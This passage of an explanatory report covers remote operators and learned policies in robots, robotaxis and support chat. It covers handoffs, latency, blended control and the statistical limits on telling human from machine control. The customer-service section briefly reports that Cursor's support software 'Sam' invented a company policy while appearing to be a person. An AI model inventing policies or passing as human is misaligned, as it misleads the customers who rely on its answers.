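# Oversight and accountability when human control and machine control cannot be told apart

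## Learned policies, remote operators and who needs to know which is acting

Many machines that work without a person beside them rely partly on software and partly on people elsewhere. A driverless taxi that meets a blocked road can send a worker in an operations centre a request for advice. A laundry robot may fold shirts by itself, while a remote operator watches through its cameras and moves its arms to fold the trousers. Some shop systems and customer-service agents also rely on people for work that customers assume is automatic. Control can pass from software to a person and back within seconds, and often nothing on the outside of the machine shows the change. This is a problem when the machine damages something or someone wants to know who was looking through its camera.

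### The software and the people behind it

A learned policy is software, trained on data, that turns what a machine senses into its next action. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts such learned mappings with rules that engineers write by hand. *SPACE* (2026), a paper on training policies with data from different robots, gives the usual formal version. At each time step t, the policy π receives an observation o_t (a camera image, for example) and outputs an action a_t, normally a command to the robot's lower-level controller. Training uses demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions, to adjust the parameters θ of a neural network so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible. This means maximising the average of log π_θ(a_t | o_t) over the recordings. Roboticists call this behaviour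 cloning, a form of imitation learning.

The demonstrations often come from people steering the robot from a distance. *MAVP* (2026), for instance, describes a policy for robots that both move about and handle objects, trained to match the human operators' recorded actions. A policy that learns well from such data will move an arm much as its operators did, so the motion alone may be a poor guide to whether a person or the policy is in control.

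In cars, the corresponding term is automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drive a car without a person at the wheel. A learned policy may be all or part of that software. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from structured pipelines, which engineers design piece by piece, to single models that learn the entire path from sensors to actions. It defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive and act without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. By that definition, whether a machine is autonomous can change from moment to moment.

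A remote operator is a person elsewhere who advises, corrects or steers a machine over a network. Companies call the job by various names, including "specialist", "tactician" and "Expert". In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles and asked what these workers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, likened the role to dispatch for human drivers. In its account, a truck that meets an unusual road closure sends a request, and a specialist supplies context. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way figures of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds for latency, the delay in sending information between machine and remote operator.

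### Why companies use both

Robots still need human help, most obviously because they keep meeting situations nobody planned for. Gammelli and colleagues observe that designers cannot list in advance every combination of circumstances a robot will meet. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told a senator in a letter that its vehicles ask for help in unusual or ambiguous situations. It said that odd stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The mix of requests changed, but Motional gave no totals, so it is unclear whether people now step in less often.

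Remote staff also serve as a backup. Waymo's cars send them a request in ambiguous situations even when the driving system could confidently proceed, which the company describes as redundancy. Tesla lets its operators move a badly placed car so that nobody has to wait for a first responder or field employee.

Companies also use human oversight to train their systems. Motional turns path plans that people have reviewed into training data, aiming to need those people less. In October 2025, 1X advertised a humanoid home robot on its *NEO* page and offered sessions in which an employee supervises the robot remotely, both to finish a chore and to help the robot learn it. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive said the company could not improve the product without customers' data and acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work at first.

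That last admission suggests that companies use remote staff partly so they can sell a robot before its software is ready. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* describes Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot that the start-up Weave Robotics offered for pre-order at $7,999, or $450 a month. Weave labelled it an early-release prototype and was open about its remote staff. The reviewer complained that much of the marketing would have looked the same for a fully autonomous robot, and that buyers were mostly hosting a machine for Weave to train its systems on. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, was less critical and argued that 1X should embrace remote operation, since subscription cleaning could bring in revenue long before the software matured and would lead towards autonomy in the meantime. His proposal depends on the company being upfront about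 when a person is in control.

### The range of arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Works every control, at the machine | Makes no decisions about movement |
| Direct remote control | Sends inputs over a network that move the machine | Carries them out, sometimes within limits on speed or force |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information or advice | Decides whether and how to move |
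| Human approval of the machine's plan | Accepts the plan, refuses it or offers another | Proposes the plan and carries out the result |
| Fully automatic | Nothing at that moment | Decides and moves |

Direct remote control is also called teleoperation or, for cars, remote driving. For the car industry, the most important distinction is between remote driving and remote assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote driving as a person performing the driving task in real time from beyond line of sight of the vehicle. It defines remote assistance as providing information or advice when an event calls for it, excluding driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

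Of the seven companies that answered the senator, only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely, as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 miles per hour and driving at no more than 10. The other six described some form of advice that the driving system can reject. The line between advice and driving is not always clear. Waymo ruled out remote driving in its letter, but also described a tool that a specially trained agent could use to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

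Companies usually class human approval as remote assistance, but it deserves a separate row because the software proposes the movement. When a Motional vehicle meets unfamiliar traffic controls, it stops, sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan, and waits for an agent to approve the plan or suggest another path. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents can approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

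A single product can use several of these arrangements in quick succession. Isaac 0 folds T-shirts alone, but when a fold goes wrong, a person may take over the arms for a correction that Weave says lasts 5 to 10 seconds. The robot can then continue by itself. A handoff is any transfer of control, or of a single decision, between the learned policy and a remote operator. A control segment is a stretch of time during which one party determines what the machine does. A minute of folding with one correction in the middle therefore contains two handoffs and three control segments. 1X offered a wider mix in NEO, with basic autonomy, scheduled sessions with its own staff, and a mode in which owners pilot the robot through a phone and a virtual-reality headset. In some research systems, such as the one in *TEAR* (2026), software uses camera evidence about the task to decide when control should pass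 to the human.

### A broken glass

Suppose a home robot is clearing the dinner table and breaks a wine glass as its hand closes on it. The owner was watching from across the room but does not know whether the learned policy or a remote operator moved the arm. This scenario is plausible. Vargas (2026) reported in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday chores.

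The owner is the user here, and can see the arm, the broken glass and whatever the app displays. The Jerusalem Post reports that NEO's app lets owners decide when an operator can take control, so a NEO owner would probably know whether a session was possible that evening. Even if one was, that would not establish that an operator closed the hand.

A dinner guest is a bystander, someone the robot affects who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms. The guest saw the same movement as the owner but has less information about what controlled it, because the guest has no app and may never have heard that such robots have remote staff.

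The company that runs the robot can see far more, if it kept the evidence. Car companies vary in what they keep. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility saves its agents' proposals in the vehicle's log and records their screens, but once the session ends it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent. A robot maker with records like Aurora's could check within minutes whether anyone was connected when the glass broke, and who it was.

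An investigator, perhaps from an insurer or a regulator, arrives after the event and depends on what the company kept and is willing or obliged to hand over. Companies can refuse requests for information, as all seven did when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked for their intervention rate, meaning how often remote operators act per mile, trip, task or hour. That request covered whole fleets, and a company might be more forthcoming about a single incident, such as one broken glass. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did establish a remote operator's part in a single incident involving a Waymo car.

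### Undisclosed, unrecorded or joint

The owner's uncertainty could have any of three causes, and from across the room they look identical.

In the undisclosed condition, the company knows who acted but does not say. Waymo, for example, told the senator that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day, but declined to release its intervention rate because it considers the numbers trade secrets. Such silence withholds a fact but does not necessarily create a false belief. Hidden human labour goes further, because a product's users or investors are led to believe that software is doing work that people do. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay on robot demonstrations, describes operators who worked behind the stage, where the crowd could not see them and so believed the performance was autonomous. Remote work that a company openly announces is not hidden labour, however much of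 it there is.

In the unrecorded condition, the company is willing to say who was in control, but its records do not show it. Attribution of control means establishing which party determined a given action. It requires a control log, a time-stamped record of handoffs, inputs and the actions that followed. All seven car companies say they log remote sessions in some form, so a complete absence of records may be a smaller worry than records that are too coarse. For a correction as short as Isaac 0's, if the robot maker's log shows only that an operator was connected between 8:40 and 8:45, the company cannot tell the owner whether the operator or the machine closed the hand.

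The third condition, joint action, can remain even with perfect records and full disclosure. Perhaps the operator pushed the arm towards the glass while the software set the strength of the grip. Researchers build systems that work roughly this way. *SAPS* (2026) presents a method that combines a person's commands with the actions a pretrained policy was about to take. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software estimates the operator's goal from gaze and arm motion, then blends the operator's input with its own planned movement. The blend can shift gradually anywhere between direct control and full autonomy. In tests, the system cut human control input by at least 60% compared with two other blending methods, and participants still reported a strong sense of control. An operator of such a system could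 sincerely claim a movement that was largely the software's, so the operator's memory is weak evidence about what happened to the glass.

Joint action can also happen in sequence, without blending. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the car in the Waymo incident relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies maintain that the driving system remains in control because it can reject bad advice. Here it did not, and a correct answer from the operator would presumably have kept the car where it was. There is no single answer to who passed the bus, but an investigator can still set out what each party contributed.

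The owner of the glass now has four practical questions. Who is responsible for the harm: the operator, the operator's employer, the maker of the software, or the owner who set the robot to work? What record exists of those few seconds, and who holds it? Who was watching? This matters even if the policy moved the arm, because an operator can be connected and looking around the dining room without touching the controls. Who was told that a remote person might be involved? It may well be that nobody told the guest.

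## How control passes between a machine and a remote person

Whether a remote operator could have broken the glass depends on what the operator could make the robot do, which varies widely between designs. Driverless-car companies have described their designs in the most detail, mainly in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

### From request to return

A handoff usually starts when the driving system cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The software sends a worker a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The car keeps control of its driving while it waits, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Motional's cars stop before sending a request. According to Tesla's letter, a rider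 can also start a handoff by asking for help, and can talk to an operator over an audio link.

At both Waymo and Zoox, the software determines when to request help from a remote worker. Waymo's workers do not watch cars for trouble, while Zoox's team monitors its fleet but steps in only after the software sends a request. If the software misreads the road but registers no uncertainty, the car may get no help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made this point in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He was less worried by frequent requests, which he considered a cost problem.

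The request then goes to a pool of workers. Waymo's system picks an available agent certified for that type of request, such as checking that the cabin is clean or suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Tesla's operators watch a queue, and internal software assigns them to cars. They cannot connect to a car at will. Two requests from the same car on the same trip may therefore reach two different people, neither of whom saw what led up to the problem.

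A pool of remote workers can also be too small to meet demand. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm, that responses slowed, and that some cars waited at intersections for them. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, though Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of these. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving off by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that a district has lost power, so that they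 send fewer requests.

Once connected, a Waymo worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Zoox's operators also hear audio from the car's microphones and see the software's planned next move. Motional sends the car's proposed plan along with the scene. Showing workers a plan probably speeds up their answers, but it may also encourage them to approve whatever the software has chosen.

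At Waymo, the worker's mildest response is then to answer a question. The worker can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board describe a Waymo worker giving a car directions to the kerb after the car struck a pedestrian in Santa Monica. Zoox's operators can also suggest a path. A Motional agent might request two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Aurora says that nobody, including an intruder on its network, can remotely operate a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator.

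Tesla gives its operators the most power. They can move a car a short way forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it at the low speeds given earlier. The car must be stationary before direct control begins, and the software first checks the connection quality and the car's condition. Waymo's nearest equivalent is its 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car out of a traffic lane, which has so far been used only in training.

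In every design except Tesla's last resort, the driving system then decides what to do with the input. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and it blocks expired commands. In one of Waymo's videos, a worker proposed a path on a blocked street, but the software held the car back because a cyclist was about to cross that path. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the worker proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. The worker and the software shared control of even this short manoeuvre, since the worker proposed the route and the software determined the timing.

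Control usually returns to the Waymo car within seconds. The car drives on and the worker goes back to the pool. If remote help can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to fetch it. Sometimes the car moves on before an answer arrives, so the records will contain a human input that had no effect.

| Company | Most that an operator can do | If the connection or the answer fails | One-way latency |
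|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Offer information or a suggestion | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a choice or approve the software's | Software blocks expired commands | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | Car moves to a safe position or stays in one | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
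| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Car comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Software checks the connection before accepting commands | Not given |
| Waymo | Propose a path; prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Car drives on until it can pull over | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | Car can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |

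### When a delay matters

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which gathered several of these latency figures in follow-up correspondence, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 35 mph covers about 4.7 metres in that time, so by the time a remote driver saw a child step off the kerb, the car would already be nearly five metres closer. The command to brake then needs time to travel back. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car covers 1.3 metres during the same delay, and at 2 mph about 27 centimetres. Low speed limits greatly reduce the danger from delay, though 1.3 metres still matters to someone standing next to the car.

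When a remote worker advises a stationary car, the network accounts for a small part of the wait. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the worker's thinking time, takes a matter of seconds. If it takes five seconds, a round trip at the overseas median latency takes half a second, a tenth of the total, compared with 0.3 seconds from an American centre. Waymo argues that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and notes that its two US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Senator Markey's office replies that the overseas figure is still two-thirds higher. Both are right, but a difference of 0.2 seconds per round trip is a minor concern when a person needs several seconds to read the scene.

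A remote worker's answer can be wrong by the time it reaches the car, because a traffic light may change or a pedestrian may step out while the worker is thinking. Zoox says its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what their sensors detect. No research or federal standard has established how much delay remote assistance can tolerate. A rough figure exists for remote driving, but Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that permits it, did not disclose its latency.

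### Advice or driving?

The companies rely on a distinction between remote driving and remote assistance from SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses. Its *J3016* (2021) starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, and detecting and classifying objects and events, but not choosing the destination. SAE's definitions resemble the British ones given earlier but are more explicit about who does what. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task and can overrule the software on steering and speed. With remote assistance, the software performs the whole task throughout.

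In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE's family of organisations, based a best practice on these definitions. AVSC (2023) covers the data a vehicle might send, the events that should trigger a request and the training workers need. According to AutoVision News, the consortium does not regard remote assistance as safety-critical, because it is not the workers' job to notice danger and step in. Aurora says it led the effort to write these definitions.

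SAE's definitions of remote assistant and remote driver have since entered state law. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its draft definitions to match them after companies objected that the draft departed from industry standards, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The finished rules won approval on 28 April 2026, the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

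Suppose a car stops at a traffic signal its software cannot read. It sends a remote worker the question "Is this light green?", the worker clicks "yes", and the car crosses the junction. The worker counts as assisting the car rather than driving it, mainly because the car does not have to act on the answer. The case is hard to classify because SAE lists the classification of objects and events as part of driving, and counts anyone who performs part of driving remotely as a remote driver. Yet SAE gives a similar case as an example of remote assistance, in which a car stops for an object in its lane and a person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE also says that a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should disregard a stop sign does not become a remote driver of the automated cars nearby.

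Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* uses a thought experiment to challenge the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. A tram-like shuttle steers itself along a fixed route while a person on board works the accelerator and brake, and that person is plainly the driver. The company moves the person to a remote centre, then replaces the pedals with two buttons marked "stop" and "go". Later the shuttle runs by itself and connects an operator only when it cannot identify a traffic light's colour with confidence. Engineers then discover that the buttons feed into a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the shuttle whenever someone presses "go". Finally the company changes the job title to "remote assistant" and says its staff do not directly drive. That last step changes nothing technical, and Koopman sees no earlier point at which the operator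 obviously stopped being a driver. He thinks anyone whose advice is highly likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety owes other road users a duty of care.

Waymo has said that a remote worker's answer is just one additional input to its software. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades. The newsletter Changing Lanes sides with the companies and compares the work to air traffic control, saying that the people help with ambiguous situations and the software can request clarification or refuse.

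That comparison suits a suggested path better than it suits the traffic light. The software can check a path against its own sensors and wait for a cyclist to pass, as Waymo's did. If it requested help because it could not read the signal, it has much less to check a "yes" against. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and then the software can weigh its own assessment against the worker's. When it has no assessment, its right to refuse has little practical effect.

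Two incidents support this. Koopman cites a January 2024 case in which, by Waymo's own account, a car followed a remote operator's incorrect command and ran a red light. A moped rider then fell, but no injuries were reported. In the school bus incident mentioned earlier, a worker wrongly answered "No" to the car's query about whether the bus's signals were active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that the software's check can fail and that an answer that counts as advice can set the car in motion.

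Koopman's view of the AVSC guidance appears to have hardened. He called it useful and timely in AutoVision News, but in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* he strongly rejects any suggestion that remote assistants play no part in safety. He and the journalist Junko Yoshida propose six roles in place of two: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The worker at the traffic light would presumably be a decider, which seems a more useful description than "driver" or "assistant" because it identifies what the person contributed without implying that they steered.

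### The same handoff in customer service

A customer-service handoff follows much the same sequence, with text or speech in place of movement. The software may request a person when it has low confidence in its answer, when the customer asks for one, or when the customer's request exceeds a limit, such as a cap on refunds. A queue assigns the conversation to a worker, who sees the transcript and usually the customer's account.

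In one common design, the software drafts a reply and the worker sends it, edits it or writes another. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines a system of this kind, whose rollout at a software company began in 2020. The study covered more than 5,000 support workers, about 1,600 of whom received suggested replies that they were free to ignore. Using workers without the tool as a comparison group, it found that access to the tool increased the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15%. Customers saw only the final message and could not have known how much of it the worker had written.

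In the other design, the software talks to the customer directly until a person takes over. If the company keeps the same display name, the customer does not see the change. On the telephone, a worker can type replies for the same synthetic voice to read out. A name is poor evidence of who is replying. In April 2025, some customers of the coding tool Cursor received support emails from "Sam", which invented a company policy and turned out to be software. Michael Truell, a co-founder, said that Cursor used AI-assisted replies as a first filter for support email and would label them from then on.

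Approving a drafted support message resembles approving a Motional car's plan, except that the car checks its surroundings again before it moves. The message normally goes out as soon as the worker presses send, so the worker is the last check on it.

### When both inputs move the machine

In the designs so far, the person and the software take turns or pass messages. Some robots combine their commands continuously, as in the arm described earlier that estimates its operator's goal from gaze and movement. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

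action = (1 − α) · policy + α · human

Here "policy" is the movement the learned policy would make, "human" is the movement the operator commands, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the robot acts alone, and at α = 1 the operator has direct remote control. Designers may fix α or let the software adjust it from moment to moment, for example by lowering it as the software's estimate of what the operator wants becomes more certain.

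Suppose a robot's hand is reaching past a wine glass towards a plate. Measure sideways positions from the centre of the glass, and say that the hand hits the glass if it passes within 7 centimetres of that point. The policy plans to go round on the left, at −10 centimetres. The operator steers round on the right, at +10. With α = 0.4, the hand goes to

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (+10) = −2 centimetres

and knocks the glass over. The policy alone would have missed it, and so would the operator. Any α between 0.15 and 0.85 produces a collision. The weights are no guide to blame either: it would be odd to call the policy 60% responsible when its own plan was safe. The fault lies in averaging two plans that were only safe separately, and the person who chose that rule was probably a designer who never saw the dining room.

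Blending two safe commands creates a danger only when the dangerous values lie between them. Suppose a glass breaks only above a certain grip force. The average of two forces below that limit is also below it, so if the glass breaks, at least one party must have asked for too much force. An investigator would therefore need both commands, the value of α at that moment, and the resulting movement.

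The car at the traffic light has a different formula for its action, π(o, m), where π is the driving software, o is the sensor data and m is the worker's message. Nothing is averaged, and the software issues every command to the wheels and brakes, which is what the companies mean when they say the software remains in control. But if the car goes whenever m is "yes" and waits whenever m is "no", the worker's answer determines whether it moves. An investigator can find out how much a worker mattered by asking what the same software would have done with a different answer.

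### How corrections become the policy

Operators can also influence a machine long after they disconnect, because companies train policies on the operators' actions. The standard reason for this is a weakness in behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. A policy trained only on good demonstrations has few examples of mistakes to learn from, so when it makes a small one, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover and is more likely to make another.

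Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The machine runs a policy trained on demonstrations and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones. An expert then labels each situation with the right action. The engineers add these labels to the original data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. If a policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of mistakes under plain behaviour cloning can grow in proportion to εT². DAgger can keep it closer to εT when the expert can recover quickly from an error. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, εT² is 10 and εT is 0.1.

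Asking an expert to label every moment is tedious, and people judge an action poorly when they cannot feel its effect. Later versions let a person watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong and hand back control afterwards. Only the takeovers need to be added to the training data. Remote operators do nearly the same thing in their normal work, so a company that sells remotely supported robots collects corrections as a by-product of the service.

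Recent methods also learn from the robot's own attempts. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published one called Recap, in which operators correct a robot as it works while a second model estimates whether each action made success more or less likely. The policy trains on the whole record, with labels that separate better actions from worse ones. Recap assumes the operators' corrections are good and labels them accordingly. Motional places similar trust in the reviewed path plans it reuses, which it describes in its letter as potential "high-confidence training data".

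Training the policy on operators' corrections should reduce the need for operators if the corrections are good. But the policy learns whatever choices the operators made, whether or not they were the best ones. Suppose ten cars meet the same kind of blocked lane, and operators send nine around the left and tell one to wait. A flexible policy trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible will go left about 90% of the time. If going left was a habit the operators picked up from one another, the policy will reproduce it. A mistaken approval can also enter the data unless someone catches it first.

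The operator's equipment also affects how the robot learns to move. Rudin (2026) argues in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that remote operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and robots trained on their recordings learn to do the same. Rudin runs Flexion, a company that trains robots mainly by trial and error in simulation, so he has an interest in making training on such recordings look bad. His claim is still plausible, because behaviour cloning cannot distinguish deliberate movements from clumsy ones.

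In the case of the broken glass, a log might show that nobody was connected when the robot's hand closed, which would rule out a live mistake by an operator. But the policy could have learned that grip from an operator's correction in someone else's kitchen months earlier, and a record of that evening would not show it.

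## Whether an observer can tell who is in control

If the owner of the broken glass has no log, they must judge from the movement of a single grasp whether the learned policy or a remote operator produced it. There is an exact mathematical limit on how accurately anyone could judge this, and experiments give a rough idea of how well people do.

### The best possible guess

Let x stand for whatever the observer sees, such as a pause before a grasp or the wording of a message. Write P_H(x) for the probability that a person in control would produce x, and P_M(x) for the probability that the policy would. The total variation distance between the two is

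TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|

where the sum covers everything the observer could have seen. TV is 0 if the person and the policy behave identically, and 1 if nothing that one of them does could ever come from the other.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies a standard result about this quantity to the detection of AI-written text. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best strategy is to name whichever was more likely to produce x. That guess is right ½ Σ max(P_H(x), P_M(x)) of the time, which works out as

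best possible accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

Suppose operators pause just before closing the hand in 55% of grasps, and the policy pauses in 45%. For an observer who can see only whether the hand paused, the total variation distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.1. The best rule is to guess "person" after a pause and "policy" otherwise, which is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

No expert or software can beat 55% on that evidence. Someone who could also see how fast the fingers moved would have different evidence, and TV might then be larger. TV also limits automatic detectors. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that the share of true cases a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. A detector that catches 90% of cases of human control with a 10% false-alarm rate is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.8.

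### Longer observation and switching

Watching for longer helps much more if control never changes. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, with independent samples from one constant source, the distance between the two possibilities approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires roughly 100 samples. In the example, if the same controller performs 100 grasps, an observer expects about 55 pauses from a person and 45 from the policy. Guessing "person" when more than half the grasps include a pause is right about 84% of the time after 100 grasps and about 98% after 400.

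Now suppose control switches at random, so that each grasp is equally likely to be the operator's or the policy's, regardless of who made the previous one. The other 399 grasps then carry no information about the one that broke the glass, and the owner is back to 55%. The owner could still use a long count to estimate the operator's overall share of the work, but the estimate would improve slowly. Its standard error would be about 25 percentage points after 400 grasps, and reducing that to 5 would take 10,000.

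Real systems fall in between, because an operator who takes over usually makes more than one movement. If the owner knew that the same party had made nine grasps in a row, going with the majority of their guesses about each grasp would be right about 62% of the time. One of Isaac 0's brief remote corrections probably involves fewer grasps than that. The owner would also have to work out when that party's control began and ended.

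An observer may do better by noticing the handoff. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes a talking on-screen agent whose remote operator could step in when a conversation flagged. Software altered the operator's voice to resemble the agent's, but the change was still obvious to the 20 people who tried this version. They knew in advance that an operator might take over, so they had a reason to listen for it. Random switching removes most of the benefit of long observation only if observers cannot detect the handoffs, and a company can work on making them harder to detect.

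### When people are rarely in control

The 55% figure is based on the assumption that a person and the policy are equally likely to be in control. In a mature product, people may control only a small share of what the machine does. If so, most of the alarms from even a very good detector will be false.

In an example with invented numbers, people control 2% of a robot's segments, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the segments the policy controls. Out of 10,000 segments, people control 200, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the policy's 9,800, so only about 16% of its 1,160 alarms are correct. Answering "policy" every time would be correct for 98% of all segments, compared with 90% for the detector. Schnell gets the same 16% for a classroom where AI writes 1% of the essays and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both AI and human essays.

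The absence of an alarm is more informative. People controlled only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged segments, so the chance of human control falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

The average share may also be the wrong starting point for judging an accident. Machines request help when a task is difficult, and that is probably when things break. If people controlled 30% of the moments in which this robot handled a wine glass, the same alarm would be right 79% of the time. Even with a good outside detector, the owner needs the company's figures to know whether to use 2% or 30%.

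### A policy that copies its operators

Behaviour cloning makes the observer's task harder because it trains the policy to do what its operators did. Given enough data, making the recorded actions as probable as possible amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly the policy's probabilities predict the operators' actions. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses a standard inequality that links this measure to detection:

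TV ≤ √(½ · KL)

If training reduces the KL divergence to 0.02, the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and an observer can tell who is in control from a single action with at most 55% accuracy. This follows from successful training, even if nobody intends to disguise who is in control.

The inequality applies to the kinds of situation the policy trained on. In other situations, a policy may do things no operator would. If a company also trains its policy on the robot's own attempts, the policy might become faster and smoother than any operator, and so easier to recognise.

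In *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation*, Christen, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested at Disney Research whether people could tell a robot's human operator from a policy trained to imitate one. They recorded less than 40 minutes of an expert driving a small two-legged robot with a handheld controller, then trained the policy to predict the expert's joystick and button inputs. The expert and the policy controlled the robot through the same movement software. Twenty employees from outside the project each met the robot four times, for 30 seconds at a time, and guessed who was in control. During the autonomous trials, the operator pretended to work the controller. Participants were right 55% of the time when the operator was in control and 54% of the time when the policy was.

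With only 80 guesses, those results are consistent with both chance and a true accuracy of 60%. Three participants with more experience of robots found a way to make the robot easier to classify than it was in ordinary use. When they walked to the edge of the area covered by the tracking cameras, the policy could no longer track them and stopped following until they came back.

### Other tests with robots

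Earlier experiments gave people much less information. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a review, describes studies in which participants had to say whether a robot pointed at a screen after a fixed delay or when an experimenter in another room pressed a key. *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) reports an experiment in which pairs of people did a button-pressing task, each beside an iCub humanoid robot. Either the other member of the pair controlled the robot's button presses remotely, or a program did, with reaction times that varied within the human range. Participants recognised human control more often than chance, but they did not reliably recognise the program. Timing alone can therefore give some sign of human control, at least when each condition has only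 one controller.

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) used a robot that could talk, move around and take packages. Half of their 34 participants dealt with a language model and half with a hidden operator, over four interactions each. Participants correctly identified which one they were dealing with in 71 of 136 cases, or 52%. In 50 of the 65 incorrect cases, they took the human operator for AI. The same voice read out the typed replies from both, the same software produced the movements, and the researchers slowed the model's answers to a human typing speed. The experiment therefore tested whether people could recognise the source of the robot's words from little more than the words themselves.

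The largest study, Nakajima's *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), surveyed 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States about robot videos. Viewers who received no explanation were right 52.4% of the time about whether a clip contained remote control. They were right about 64.7% of the remotely controlled clips and 44.6% of the others. The higher figure is weak evidence of skill at spotting remote control, because viewers also suspected it in more than half of the clips that had none.

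The results are easier to compare after separating out this tendency to favour one answer:

| Study | Answered "person" when a person was in control | Answered "person" when software was | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hriscu and colleagues | 26% | 22% | 4 points |
| Nakajima | 65% | 55% | 9 points |
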